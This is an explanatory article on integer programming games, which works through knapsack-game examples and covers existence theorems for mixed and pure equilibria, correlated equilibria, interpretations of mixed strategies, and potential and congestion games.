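# Integer programming games: when equilibria exist and how they are computed

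## What an integer programming game is

In an integer programming game, each player chooses a strategy by solving an optimization problem in which some or all of the variables must be whole numbers, and each player's result also depends on what the others choose. These games combine game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, with integer programming, which studies the best choice among options that come in whole units, such as which plants to open or how many trucks to send. *Rational Generating Functions and Integer Programming Games* (Köppe, Ryan and Queyranne, 2008) introduced the class. Its first example was a market in which manufacturers sell indivisible goods and pay a fixed cost for each product they make.

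The tutorial *Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2023) lists later applications in production and inventory, the siting of hydrogen fuel stations, the defence of cloud networks and the exchange of kidneys between countries. *Computing Nash Equilibria for Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso, 2020) studies a kidney game in which two countries each have a pool of patients with willing but incompatible donors. Each country selects the cycles of donor swaps it wants, no patient–donor pair may appear in more than one cycle, and a cross-border swap goes ahead only if both countries select it. The variables have to be integers because a swap cannot be partly carried out.

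### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, with a set of strategies and a payoff for each player. A player's payoff is a number that depends on everyone's strategies, and the player tries to maximize it. Some models instead have each player minimize a cost, which is the negative of a payoff. A profile consists of one strategy for each player.

Integer programming games are simultaneous: all players commit to a strategy before seeing what the others have done. They are also non-cooperative, so each player considers only their own payoff. Finally, they assume complete information, which means every player knows the others' possible strategies and payoffs. In their tutorial, Carvalho and colleagues count complete information among the most restrictive assumptions. It is clearly restrictive for competing firms, which seldom know each other's costs.

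Player p chooses a strategy xᵖ, the other players choose strategies x⁻ᵖ, and player p receives the payoff Πᵖ(xᵖ, x⁻ᵖ). Once x⁻ᵖ is fixed, player p faces an ordinary optimization problem, and any optimal solution is a best response to x⁻ᵖ. A player's regret is the amount that player could gain by switching to a best response, so it is zero exactly when the player is already playing one.

A pure equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest:

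Πᵖ(xᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) ≥ Πᵖ(x̂ᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) for every player p and every strategy x̂ᵖ open to p.

Such a profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. The condition covers only deviations by one player at a time, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if two players would both gain by switching together.

Some games have no pure equilibrium, and players may then do better by randomizing. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies, and its support is the set of strategies with positive probability. A mixed equilibrium is a profile of independent mixed strategies from which no player gains in expectation by deviating alone. A pure equilibrium is the special case in which every player puts probability 1 on a single strategy.

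To check whether mixed strategies form an equilibrium, it is enough to consider deviations to pure strategies. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For the same reason, when a player mixes among finitely many pure strategies in equilibrium, each must be a best response, so they all earn the same expected payoff. If one earned less, the player would gain by dropping it. Most hand calculations of mixed equilibria use this equality.

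### Linear programs, integer programs and the convex hull

A linear program is the problem of finding real numbers x₁, …, xₙ that maximize a linear function, such as 2x₁ + x₂, subject to linear inequalities. In matrix form, the inequalities are Ax ≤ b, with one row of A for each constraint. The points that satisfy all the constraints form a solid region with flat sides, called a polyhedron, or a polytope if the region is bounded. Over a polytope, at least one optimal solution lies at a corner.

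An integer program adds the requirement that the variables take whole-number values. If only some of them must, the program is mixed-integer. A binary variable, which can be only 0 or 1, represents a yes-or-no decision. The integer requirement reduces the solid region to separate points, or separate slices in the mixed case, which makes the problem much harder in theory. In practice, as the tutorial notes, commercial and open-source solvers now handle large instances reliably, and most algorithms for integer programming games depend on them.

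Two items each weigh 2, and a bag can hold a weight of 3. If the binary variables x₁ and x₂ indicate whether each item is packed, the constraint is 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3. Together the items weigh 4, so the feasible points are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

The continuous relaxation keeps the same constraints but drops the integer requirement. Here each variable may take any value from 0 to 1 as long as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, which gives a region with five corners, of which (1, ½) and (½, 1) are fractional. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the feasible integer points. In this example it is the triangle with corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), which contains the nonnegative points with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and is only part of the relaxed region.

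The largest value of 2x₁ + x₂ over the three feasible points is 2, at (1,0). Over the relaxation it is 2.5, at (1, ½), which would require half an item. Over the convex hull it is 2 again. For any linear function and any finite feasible set, the maximum over the hull equals the maximum over the set, because the corners of the hull are themselves feasible points. If one had the inequalities that describe the hull, one could therefore solve the integer program as a linear program. Large problems may have far too many of these inequalities to write down, so solvers generate the useful ones as they go.

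### The definition of the class

In the definition of Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso, an integer programming game has a finite set of players, and the strategy set of player p is

Xᵖ = { xᵖ : Aᵖxᵖ ≤ bᵖ, and xᵖᵢ ∈ ℕ for i = 1, …, Bₚ }.

The matrix Aᵖ and the vector bᵖ have rational entries. The first Bₚ of the player's variables must be whole numbers and the remaining ones, if any, may take real values. The payoff Πᵖ is a continuous function of the whole profile, and a computer must be able to evaluate it in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Player p then solves

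maximize Πᵖ(xᵖ, x⁻ᵖ) subject to xᵖ ∈ Xᵖ.

An integer programming game with a single player is a mixed-integer optimization problem. With several players, the rivals' variables affect a player's payoff but not the player's constraints, so no player can make another's strategy infeasible. Models with shared constraints lack this property and belong to a wider class, which Hao, Lee and colleagues (2026) call generalized integer programming games in *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints*.

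The original definition, from Köppe and colleagues, was narrower. Each player's strategies were the lattice points of a polytope (the points in it whose coordinates are all integers), and payoffs were integers. A polytope is bounded, so every player had finitely many strategies. The later definition allows some variables to be continuous, so a firm can decide both whether to open a production line and how many litres to run through it. It also allows unbounded strategy sets, so a player may have infinitely many strategies even when all variables are integers. Payoffs can be any real numbers.

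The continuity requirement excludes none of the older games, since any function on a finite set of points is continuous. The switch to natural numbers doesn't exclude any either, because a bounded integer variable can be shifted until its smallest value is zero. But games under the wider definition need not be finite, so theorems about finite games no longer apply directly to all of them.

The term "integer programming game" has no settled definition. The tutorial attributes the mixed-integer form to Köppe and colleagues, although the definition in their 2008 text allows only integer points. The tutorial's own definition is broader and replaces Ax ≤ b with general, possibly nonlinear, constraints. *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm* (Dragotto and Scatamacchia, 2021) keeps to bounded integer variables. The documentation of ZERO's *IPG*, an open-source solver, describes games with linear constraints,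 some integer variables and costs in which each player's variables multiply those of the rivals. *When do Mixed-Integer Games Admit Rational Equilibria?* (Duguet, Harks and colleagues, June 2026) still associates the name with purely integer games and treats mixed-integer games as the next step. Anyone applying a theorem about integer programming games should check whether it assumes that all variables are integer and whether it assumes bounds.

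### The knapsack game

The standard test case extends the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. There are n items and m players, and each player has a budget. In the formulation of Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso, a player with binary variables x₁, …, xₙ solves

maximize Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ + Σₖ Σᵢ cₖᵢ xᵢxᵏᵢ subject to Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ ≤ W,

where xᵏᵢ is 1 if rival k selects item i, and k runs over all the rivals. The values vᵢ, the weights wᵢ, the budget W and the interaction terms cₖᵢ differ from player to player. One can read the items as projects and the players as investors. A positive cₖᵢ means that the player benefits when rival k backs project i as well, and a negative one means that the player loses by it.

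The knapsack game is popular because it is about as simple as a purely integer game can be. Each player treats the rivals' choices as constants, so the payoff is linear in the player's own variables and a best response solves an ordinary knapsack problem. Hao and colleagues describe knapsack games as an established benchmark for computing equilibria.

Even very small instances can have several equilibria. In an example from the tutorial, each of two players has room for one of two items. Player 2 earns 3 from item 1 or 5 from item 2, but loses 5 or 4, respectively, if player 1 takes the same item. The game has two pure equilibria, in which the players take different items, and a third in which both randomize. In the third, player 1 takes item 1 with probability 2/9, and player 2 takes it with probability 2/5. Player 2 is willing to randomize only if both items give the same expected payoff.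 If player 1 takes item 1 with probability p, player 2 expects 3 − 5p from item 1 and 5 − 4(1 − p) = 1 + 4p from item 2, which are equal only at p = 2/9.

### The two-item example

Other instances have no pure equilibrium at all. Let players A and B each choose among the same two items, under the weight limit used above. Player A chooses binary x₁ and x₂ with 2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3 and maximizes

x₁ + x₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂.

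Player B chooses binary y₁ and y₂ with 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 3 and maximizes

2y₁ + 2y₂ − x₁y₁ − x₂y₂.

In this knapsack game, each player can take nothing, item 1 or item 2, which gives nine profiles. Either item is worth 1 to A, or 2 if B takes it too. Either item is worth 2 to B, or 1 if A takes it too. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B takes nothing | B takes item 1 | B takes item 2 |
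|---|---|---|---|
| **A takes nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **A takes item 1** | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **A takes item 2** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Taking nothing is worse for either player than taking item 1, whatever the other does, so neither player does so in any equilibrium. In the four remaining profiles, each player holds either item 1 or item 2. If they hold the same item, B gains by switching, and if they hold different items, A gains by switching to match B, so there is no pure equilibrium.

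There is exactly one mixed equilibrium. Let q be the probability that B takes item 1. A expects 1 + q from item 1 and 2 − q from item 2. If q were above ½, A would take item 1 for certain, B's only best response would be item 2, and q would be 0, a contradiction. The same argument with the items exchanged rules out q below ½, so q = ½. Now let p be the probability that A takes item 1. B expects 2 − p from item 1 and 1 + p from item 2. Since B uses both items, these must be equal, so p = ½. Each player takes each item with probability ½ and expects a payoff of 1.5.

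### Games given by payoff tables

A table like the one above is the usual way to describe a finite game, and textbooks call it the normal form. Any such game can be rewritten as an integer programming game with one binary variable for each strategy. Give A the variables a₀, a₁ and a₂, one for each row, with the constraint a₀ + a₁ + a₂ = 1, so that exactly one of them equals 1. Give B the variables b₀, b₁ and b₂ for the columns in the same way. Then multiply every entry of the table by the two variables that select its cell, and add up the results. A's payoff becomes

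a₁b₀ + 2a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₀ + a₂b₁ + 2a₂b₂.

For any profile, only one of the nine products equals 1, so the sum gives the right entry. With m players, each product has m factors. Köppe and colleagues avoid the products by adding the m variables that select a cell and subtracting m − 1. The result is 1 if the players have chosen that cell and at most 0 otherwise, so the payoff can be built from maxima of linear functions. The new description is no larger than the table it replaces.

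The reverse translation, from an integer programming game to a payoff table, can be impractical or impossible. A player with n binary variables can have up to 2ⁿ strategies. In a two-player knapsack game with 30 items, 91 numbers describe each player's problem: 30 values, 30 weights, 30 interaction terms and a budget. If the budgets are loose enough to allow every selection of items, each player has 2³⁰ strategies, a little over a billion, and the payoff table has more than 10¹⁸ cells. With continuous variables, there is no finite table. In *Integer Programming Games*, a monograph with the same title as the tutorial, Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues (2025) present the use of constraints to describe strategies, instead of listing them, as the main departure from traditional game theory.

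The compact description also changes what counts as a fast algorithm, because running time is measured against the size of the input. When the input is a table, checking every cell finds all the pure equilibria with a modest amount of work for the table's size. The knapsack game is defined by only 182 numbers, and the same search would take far too long relative to that input. In general, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is harder than solving an ordinary integer program.

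### Games with convex strategy sets

The other well-developed part of the theory concerns games in which each strategy set is convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points) and each payoff is concave in the player's own variables. In *Existence of Nash equilibria on integer programming games*, Carvalho, Lodi and Pedroso (2017) give the example of the classical Cournot competition model, in which firms choose how much of a good to put on the market. When such payoffs are smooth, conditions on their slopes (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) identify a best response under mild assumptions. One can then find a pure equilibrium by solving all players' conditions as a single system.

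This method fails at the first step when variables must be integers. In the two-item example, (1,0) and (0,1) are strategies, but their midpoint, (½, ½), is not. A player at (1,0) cannot make a small move in any direction, so the slope of the payoff there does not determine whether (1,0) is optimal.

The version of Cournot competition in Köppe and colleagues shows why modellers use integer variables despite the difficulty. Production levels are integers, and a fixed cost F enters the payoff as max{−F, −Fs}, where s is the number of units produced. This term is 0 when s = 0 and −F when s is any positive integer, so the firm pays the fixed cost once if it produces anything. If s could be a fraction, a firm could make a tenth of a unit for a tenth of the fixed cost.

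### Games in which one player moves first

In a leader–follower game, also known as a Stackelberg game or bilevel program, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The leader's problem contains the follower's, because the leader looks for the strategy that gives it the best outcome after the follower responds. The 2025 monograph also calls these sequential models integer programming games, but most of the research literature uses the term only for simultaneous ones.

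The order of moves changes the outcome of the two-item example. If A leads, B sees which item A took and takes the other, so A earns 1 and B earns 2. If B leads, A takes the same item as B, so A earns 2 and B earns 1. Neither player needs to randomize, and whoever moves second earns half a unit more than in the mixed equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

The tutorial compares sequential and simultaneous play in a game over a computer network, where a defender chooses which nodes to protect and an attacker chooses which to attack. Carvalho and colleagues divided the best payoff the defender could get under any pair of strategies by the defender's payoff in the computed solution, so a ratio of 1 is ideal. Over 20 instances with ten nodes each, the ratio averaged 1.43 when the attacker could see the defence first and 1.05 when both moved at once. Part of that gap arises because, for the simultaneous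 game, they chose the solution that was best for the defender among the strategy pairs where neither player could gain more than a set amount by switching strategy.

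## When a mixed equilibrium exists

Carvalho and colleagues proved in 2017 that an integer programming game has a mixed equilibrium whenever each player's strategy set is nonempty and bounded and the payoffs are continuous. They consider these conditions easy to meet in applications, because limited resources bound what players can do. The theorem gives no method for finding the equilibrium. The equilibrium also need not be pure, as in the two-item example, which meets the conditions but has only a mixed equilibrium.

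### Finite games

When all variables are bounded integers, each player has finitely many strategies, so a mixed equilibrium exists. Nash (1949) showed in *Equilibrium points in n-person games* that every finite game has one.

A mixed strategy over three pure strategies consists of three nonnegative probabilities that sum to 1, so the player's mixed strategies form a triangle. With more pure strategies, they form a higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which is still convex and compact. A set in ordinary space is compact if it is bounded and closed, and it is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

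In Nash's terminology, a mixed profile Q counters a mixed profile P if each player's strategy in Q is a best response to the other players' strategies in P. At least one profile counters each P, and the set of profiles that counter P is convex because a mixture of two best responses is also a best response. If profiles Qₙ counter profiles Pₙ, and the two sequences converge to Q and P respectively, then Q counters P because expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities.

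By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, if a rule with these properties assigns to each point of a compact convex set a subset of that set, then some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. Here that point is a profile that counters itself, so every player is playing a best response. In the two-item example, the only such profile has both players choosing each item with probability ½.

### Games with continuous variables

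A player with a continuous variable has infinitely many strategies, so the player's mixed strategies form an infinite-dimensional set. Kakutani's theorem covers only finite-dimensional sets. *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) removes this restriction and concludes that a game has a mixed equilibrium if its strategy sets are compact and its payoffs are continuous.

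To prove the fixed-point theorem, Glicksberg approximated the infinite-dimensional set by the weighted averages of finitely many of its points, found a fixed point there with Kakutani's theorem, and took a limit as the approximation became finer. To apply the theorem to games, he treated two probability distributions as close if continuous functions have nearly the same average under both. Under this definition, the distributions over a compact set also form a compact set, and expected payoffs are continuous if the original payoffs are. The rest of the argument follows Nash's.

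A bounded mixed-integer strategy set is compact. Suppose, for example, that a firm chooses a binary variable y, which is 1 if its plant is open, and an output x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 10y. The output must be 0 if y = 0 and can be anything from 0 to 10 if y = 1. The strategy set is therefore a point and a separate segment. Both are closed and bounded, so the set is compact.

The general case works the same way. Bounded integer variables have only finitely many combinations of values. For each combination, the feasible values of the remaining variables are defined by non-strict linear inequalities, so they form a polytope or an empty set. A union of finitely many polytopes is closed and bounded, hence compact.

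The firm's strategy set is not convex, since the midpoint of (0,0) and (10,1) would require half an open plant. Glicksberg's theorem does not require convex strategy sets because its fixed-point argument uses the set of mixed strategies, which is convex because the average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution. For example, closing the plant with probability ½ and running it at full capacity with probability ½ is a mixed strategy. Some algorithms replace each strategy set with its convex hull, but the existence proof does not require this.

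### What happens without bounds

A game can lack a mixed equilibrium when its strategy sets are unbounded. In one example, two players each name a natural number. The player with the larger number receives 1 and the other loses 1, and a tie gives both 0. The payoffs are continuous, since any function on the integers is, so the only condition that fails is the boundedness of the strategy sets. Abraham Wald introduced this game as a counterexample in 1945, according to *Existence of equilibria in countable games* (2012).

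The game has no equilibrium, even a mixed one. Whatever distribution player B uses, its probabilities sum to 1, so there is some number N such that B names N or more with probability below 0.01. By naming N, player A wins with probability above 0.99 and has an expected payoff above 0.98. In an equilibrium, A's expected payoff would therefore have to be above 0.98, and by the same argument so would B's, which is impossible because the two payoffs always sum to zero.

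An equilibrium exists once the numbers are capped. With a cap of 100, both players name 100 and neither can gain by deviating. With a cap of 1,000, both name 1,000. A modeller who adds a bound only to satisfy the theorem should therefore check whether the equilibrium lies at the bound, because the choice of bound may then be determining the result.

Wald's game has no mixed equilibrium, although its payoffs stay between −1 and 1. With unbounded payoffs, a player may have no best response. In a 2020 construction, Carvalho and colleagues give one player the payoff (1 − z)w, where w is that player's own real variable, with no upper limit, and z is a rival's binary variable. A larger w is always better unless the rival chooses z = 1 with certainty, so an equilibrium can exist only if the rival is willing to make that choice. Deciding whether such games have an equilibrium is computationally hard.

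Boundedness is sufficient for existence but not necessary. *Existence of equilibria in countable games* also describes a game in which two players each choose any integer, and player 1 wins if both are odd or both are even. The game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses an even number with probability ½.

Another way to give Wald's game an equilibrium is to relax the definition of probability. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability of an infinite list of separate outcomes is the sum of their individual probabilities. If additivity need hold only for finite lists, a player can spread probability over the natural numbers so thinly that every number has probability zero. *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) shows that such strategies form equilibria of Wald's game, but that they do not determine Player 1's expected payoff, which can be anything from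 −1 to 1 depending on how one combines the two distributions. Equilibria therefore exist in a formal sense, but they don't predict who wins, and a computer could not draw a number from the strategies.

### Fixed costs and continuity

Fixed costs are a common source of discontinuous payoffs. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 10 minus their total output, and each pays a fixed cost of 5 if it produces anything. If a firm produces x and its rival produces x′, the firm earns (10 − x − x′)x − 5 when x is positive and 0 when x is 0. Its payoff falls by 5 as soon as its output rises above zero, so Glicksberg's theorem does not apply.

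An on/off variable removes the jump. Let the firm choose x and a binary y to maximize

(10 − x − x′)x − 5y subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 10y.

The payoff is now a polynomial, and the strategy set is the compact point-and-segment set described above, so a mixed equilibrium exists. The new model adds one strategy, (x, y) = (0, 1), in which the firm pays the fixed cost and produces nothing. That strategy always earns 5 less than (0, 0), so no firm uses it in equilibrium. Every equilibrium of the new model is therefore also an equilibrium of the original discontinuous model. Carvalho and colleagues reformulate a lot-sizing game in the same way. In that game, firms plan production, stocks and sales over several periods, and a separate binary variable for each period triggers a setup cost.

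The device does not work for every jump. Suppose a firm loses 1 on each unit but receives a subsidy of 5 for any positive output x. It earns 5 − x when x is positive and 0 when x is 0, so it wants the smallest positive output, which does not exist. The firm therefore has no best response, and the game has no equilibrium. Writing the payoff as 5y − x with 0 ≤ x ≤ 10y would make it continuous, but the firm would then choose y = 1 and x = 0 and collect the subsidy without producing anything. Modeling the subsidy properly requires a minimum output, such as x ≥ y.

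Some games with discontinuous payoffs still have equilibria. In an exercise from *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001), two investors each spend between 0 and 1 dollar. The larger spender wins a dollar and a tie splits it, so payoffs jump at ties. If one investor draws the amount uniformly from 0 to 1, the other wins with probability b by spending b, for an expected profit of b − b = 0 at every b. Both investors drawing their amounts uniformly is therefore an equilibrium.

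### Separable payoffs and finite support

In the investors' equilibrium, each player mixes over an interval of amounts. An algorithm cannot list all the strategies in such a mixture, and with less convenient distributions it may have no usable description of the equilibrium. This can happen even when payoffs are continuous. *Separable and Low-Rank Continuous Games* (Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2007) cites a two-player game by Oliver Gross whose payoffs are ratios of polynomials. In its only equilibrium, both players draw from the Cantor distribution, which gives no single strategy positive probability. It spreads probability over what remains of an interval after one removes its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever.

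Separable payoffs avoid this difficulty. A payoff is separable if it is a finite sum of products in which each factor depends on one player's strategy. With two players it has the form

Π(x, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ fᵢ(x) gⱼ(y),

where the aᵢⱼ are numbers and the functions fᵢ and gⱼ are continuous. The players share the same lists of functions but may have different coefficients. All polynomial payoffs are separable, including those of the knapsack game.

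Let kₚ be the number of functions in player p's list. For any mixed equilibrium of a game with separable payoffs and bounded strategy sets, there is an equilibrium with the same payoffs in which each player p uses at most kₚ + 1 pure strategies. Stein and colleagues proved this for separable games in general, and Carvalho and colleagues applied it to integer programming games.

The proof represents each pure strategy x as the point (f₁(x), …, fₖ(x)). A mixed strategy corresponds to a weighted average of these points, and everyone's expected payoff depends only on that average. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in k-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of them. The player can switch to a mixture of the corresponding strategies without changing any expected payoff, so the profile remains an equilibrium.

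In an example from the 2020 paper by Carvalho and colleagues, player A chooses x₁, x₂ and x₃ and player B chooses y. Their payoffs are

A: x₁x₂ + x₁x₃y

B: x₂x₃y.

A's list is x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, so k = 3 and A needs at most four strategies. B's list is y and the constant 1, which the term x₁x₂ requires, so k = 2 and B needs at most three.

Stein and colleagues also derive a tighter limit on how many strategies a player needs to mix. In equilibrium, every strategy a player mixes gives that player the same payoff, so changing the probabilities of these strategies matters only through its effect on the other players. The limit is therefore one more than the number of non-constant functions through which the player's strategy affects the other players' payoffs. In the example, A affects B only through x₂x₃, and B affects A only through y, so each player needs at most two strategies.

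For a knapsack game with n items, this count gives n + 1, so a player in the 30-item game described earlier needs at most 31 strategies in some equilibrium. The same limit holds for games with n variables per player and quadratic payoffs in which each interaction term multiplies one of the player's variables by one of a rival's. The 2017 paper by Carvalho and colleagues gives a larger limit for these games, 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2, which is 56 instead of 11 when n = 10. Its count leaves out the squares of the variables, which is correct only for binary variables, because they equal their own squares. The larger limit still holds in general because a player's own squares do not affect the rivals.

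### Correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, the players' choices need not be independent, as they must be in a mixed equilibrium. A third party draws a strategy profile from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player only their own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from their recommended strategy while the others follow theirs.

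Osborne and Rubinstein show how this can help both players:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has pure equilibria with payoffs (2, 7) and (7, 2), and a mixed equilibrium that gives each player an expected payoff of 4⅔. Suppose the third party chooses (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left) with probability ⅓ each. If the row player is told "Bottom", she knows that the column player will play Left, so Bottom gives her 7 and Top would give her 6. If she is told "Top", Left and Right are equally likely, so her expected payoff is 4 from Top and 3.5 from Bottom. The column player's position is symmetric, so both players follow their instructions, and each has an expected payoff of 5.

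In the two-item example, allowing correlation adds no new equilibria. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that A is told to take item i and B is told to take item j. A wants to match, so A obeys only if p₁₁ ≥ p₁₂ and p₂₂ ≥ p₂₁. B wants to differ, so B obeys only if p₁₂ ≥ p₂₂ and p₂₁ ≥ p₁₁. Together these give p₁₁ ≥ p₁₂ ≥ p₂₂ ≥ p₂₁ ≥ p₁₁, so all four probabilities equal ¼, as in the mixed equilibrium.

Whenever a mixed equilibrium exists, so does a correlated one. The third party can draw each player's strategy independently from that player's equilibrium mixed strategy and recommend it. Because the draws are independent, a recommendation gives a player no information about the other players' draws, so the recommended strategy is still a best response to their mixed strategies.

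Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2008), in *Correlated Equilibria in Continuous Games*, point out that when variables are continuous, checking one recommended strategy at a time is too weak a test for a correlated equilibrium. Each recommendation may have probability zero, so every continuous distribution would pass in any game. The standard definition instead requires that no player can raise their expected payoff by using a rule that assigns a replacement to every possible recommendation.

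### Interpreting mixed strategies

A firm choosing between two production plans normally studies them and picks one rather than choosing at random, and a mixed equilibrium gives it no reason to randomize. In the two-item example, A would do equally well with any other probabilities, and ½ matters only because it keeps B indifferent. The economist John Harsanyi said at a Nobel seminar that mixed equilibria are potentially unstable because players have so many best responses (*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

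Deliberate randomization makes most sense when a player has something to hide, as when a network's defender does not want an attacker to know which nodes are protected. Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that a mixed equilibrium explains why players randomize even in such cases. Tax authorities, for example, audit at random, but they want taxpayers to know how often, and they prefer some audit rates to others, whereas in a mixed equilibrium they would be indifferent.

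In another interpretation, each firm picks a single plan, and the probabilities in its mixed strategy are its rivals' beliefs about which plan it will pick. This answers the objection about coin tossing but, as Osborne and Rubinstein note, it predicts little. In the two-item example, it implies only that each player takes one of the two items.

In his doctoral thesis, which Kuhn and colleagues quote, Nash interpreted mixed strategies in terms of populations. Participants drawn at random from large populations play the game repeatedly, and each probability is the share of a population that uses a given strategy. Individuals need not randomize or understand the whole game, as long as they learn from experience which strategies have the highest payoffs. This interpretation suits a market with many similar small firms better than two companies deciding once where to build plants. Whether the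 population reaches an equilibrium also depends on how participants learn. The economist Jörgen Weibull showed at the same seminar that a population whose members only imitate one another can settle into a state that is not an equilibrium, because nobody tries a strategy that is not already in use.

If the same firms meet repeatedly, the probabilities could instead describe how often each firm uses each plan over time. But a mixed equilibrium requires the firms to choose independently, and repeated play need not lead to that. Stein and colleagues describe learning procedures, due to Stoltz and Lugosi, in which each player avoids regret over past rounds without knowing the rivals' payoffs. These procedures converge to correlated equilibria, which need not be mixed equilibria.

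Harsanyi explained mixed strategies by adding small random fluctuations to the payoffs. Each player then has a definite best choice, which looks random to rivals who cannot see that player's fluctuation. He showed that almost all mixed equilibria arise from pure equilibria of a game modified in this way. This is probably the most natural explanation for a firm whose costs vary a little from week to week, although it drops the assumption that players know one another's exact payoffs.

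Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the original objection has force. They argue that pure equilibria are more plausible outcomes than mixed ones in games with many strategies, because real players have limited computing power.

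## When a pure equilibrium exists, and when best responses lead to one

Bounded strategy sets guarantee a mixed equilibrium but not a pure one. A theorem of Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan, which Carvalho and colleagues cite for Cournot competition, guarantees a pure equilibrium if every strategy set is convex and compact and every payoff is continuous and concave in the player's own variables. The theorem does not apply to games with integer variables, so guaranteeing a pure equilibrium in an integer programming game requires further structure, such as a potential function or best responses that move in a consistent direction.

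### Why the proof for convex games fails

The proof resembles Nash's for finite games but applies Kakutani's theorem to pure profiles instead of mixed ones. Each player's best responses form a convex set, because the midpoint of two best responses is a feasible strategy and, by concavity, its payoff is at least as high as theirs.

With integer variables, that midpoint may not be a strategy, and best responses can jump past the point where they would have met. Sagratella (2015), in *Computing all solutions of Nash equilibrium problems with discrete strategy sets*, gives an example in which two players choose integers x and y from 0 to 9 and minimize these costs:

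Player 1: ½x² + xy − 9x

Player 2: ½y² − xy

Player 1's best response is 9 − y, and player 2's is x. If the players could choose any real numbers, the only equilibrium would be x = y = 4.5. In integers, the two conditions would require 2x = 9, so there is no pure equilibrium, even though the strategy sets are bounded and each player's cost is smooth and strictly convex in their own variable. The game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses 4 or 5 with probability ½ each. The rival's number then averages 4.5, which makes 4 and 5 equally good.

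### Potential functions

A potential function is a single function Φ of the profile that rises whenever a player makes an improving deviation. Any profile that maximizes Φ is a pure equilibrium, because an improving deviation from it would raise Φ above its maximum. Carvalho and colleagues take this result from Monderer and Shapley.

If every player has finitely many strategies, Φ has a maximizer. With continuous variables, Φ has one if it is continuous and the strategy sets are bounded.

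A potential is exact if it changes by the same amount as the deviating player's payoff. An exact potential exists when players interact in pairs and each interaction is worth the same to both members of the pair. Suppose player p's payoff is

Πᵖ(x) = gᵖ(xᵖ) + Σₖ Iₚₖ(xᵖ, xᵏ),

where k runs over the rivals and Iₚₖ(xᵖ, xᵏ) = Iₖₚ(xᵏ, xᵖ). Let Φ be the sum of gᵖ(xᵖ) over all players plus the sum of Iₚₖ(xᵖ, xᵏ) over all pairs, with each pair counted once. When player p changes strategy, the only terms of Φ that change are gᵖ and p's interactions with each rival. Together these terms are exactly Πᵖ, so Φ and Πᵖ change by the same amount.

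This argument holds for any strategy sets, including those restricted by integer requirements and budgets. A knapsack game therefore has an exact potential if, for every item and every pair of players, the two players' interaction terms are equal. Scaling each player's payoff by a positive constant doesn't change anyone's best responses, so it is enough for the terms to be equal after such scaling.

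In the two-item example, the interaction terms are +1 for A and −1 for B. If B's term is changed to +1, B maximizes 2y₁ + 2y₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, and the game has the exact potential

Φ = x₁ + x₂ + 2y₁ + 2y₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₂.

The table gives A's payoff, B's payoff and the potential. Profiles in which a player takes nothing have a potential of at most 2.

| | B takes item 1 | B takes item 2 |
|---|---|---|
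| **A takes item 1** | 2, 3; Φ = 4 | 1, 2; Φ = 3 |
| **A takes item 2** | 1, 2; Φ = 3 | 2, 3; Φ = 4 |

The game now has two pure equilibria, one where both players take item 1 and one where both take item 2. The mixed equilibrium with probabilities of ½ also remains, but its expected payoffs are 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so both players do worse than in either pure equilibrium.

A pure equilibrium need not maximize the potential. In another of Sagratella's examples, two players choose integers x and y from 0 to 9 and minimize these costs:

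Player 1: 4.5x² + 7xy − 72x

Player 2: 4.5y² + 7xy − 72y

The interaction term 7xy is the same for both players, so the game has an exact potential. The pure equilibria are (3,6), (4,5), (5,4) and (6,3), but only (4,5) and (5,4) maximize the potential. Moving from (3,6) to (4,5) would require both players to change at once. Maximizing the potential therefore finds a pure equilibrium but can miss others.

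### Congestion games

In a congestion game, players choose from a common set of resources, such as the links of a road network, and each resource costs more, or at least no less, as more players use it. Let dⱼ(t) be the cost of resource j to each user when t players use it. Rosenthal's proof that these games have pure equilibria uses the function

R = Σⱼ [dⱼ(1) + dⱼ(2) + … + dⱼ(tⱼ)],

where tⱼ is the number of players using resource j. A player who leaves resource j saves dⱼ(tⱼ), and R loses the same term. A player who joins resource k pays dₖ(tₖ + 1), and R gains that term. R therefore changes by exactly as much as the player's cost, so −R is an exact potential.

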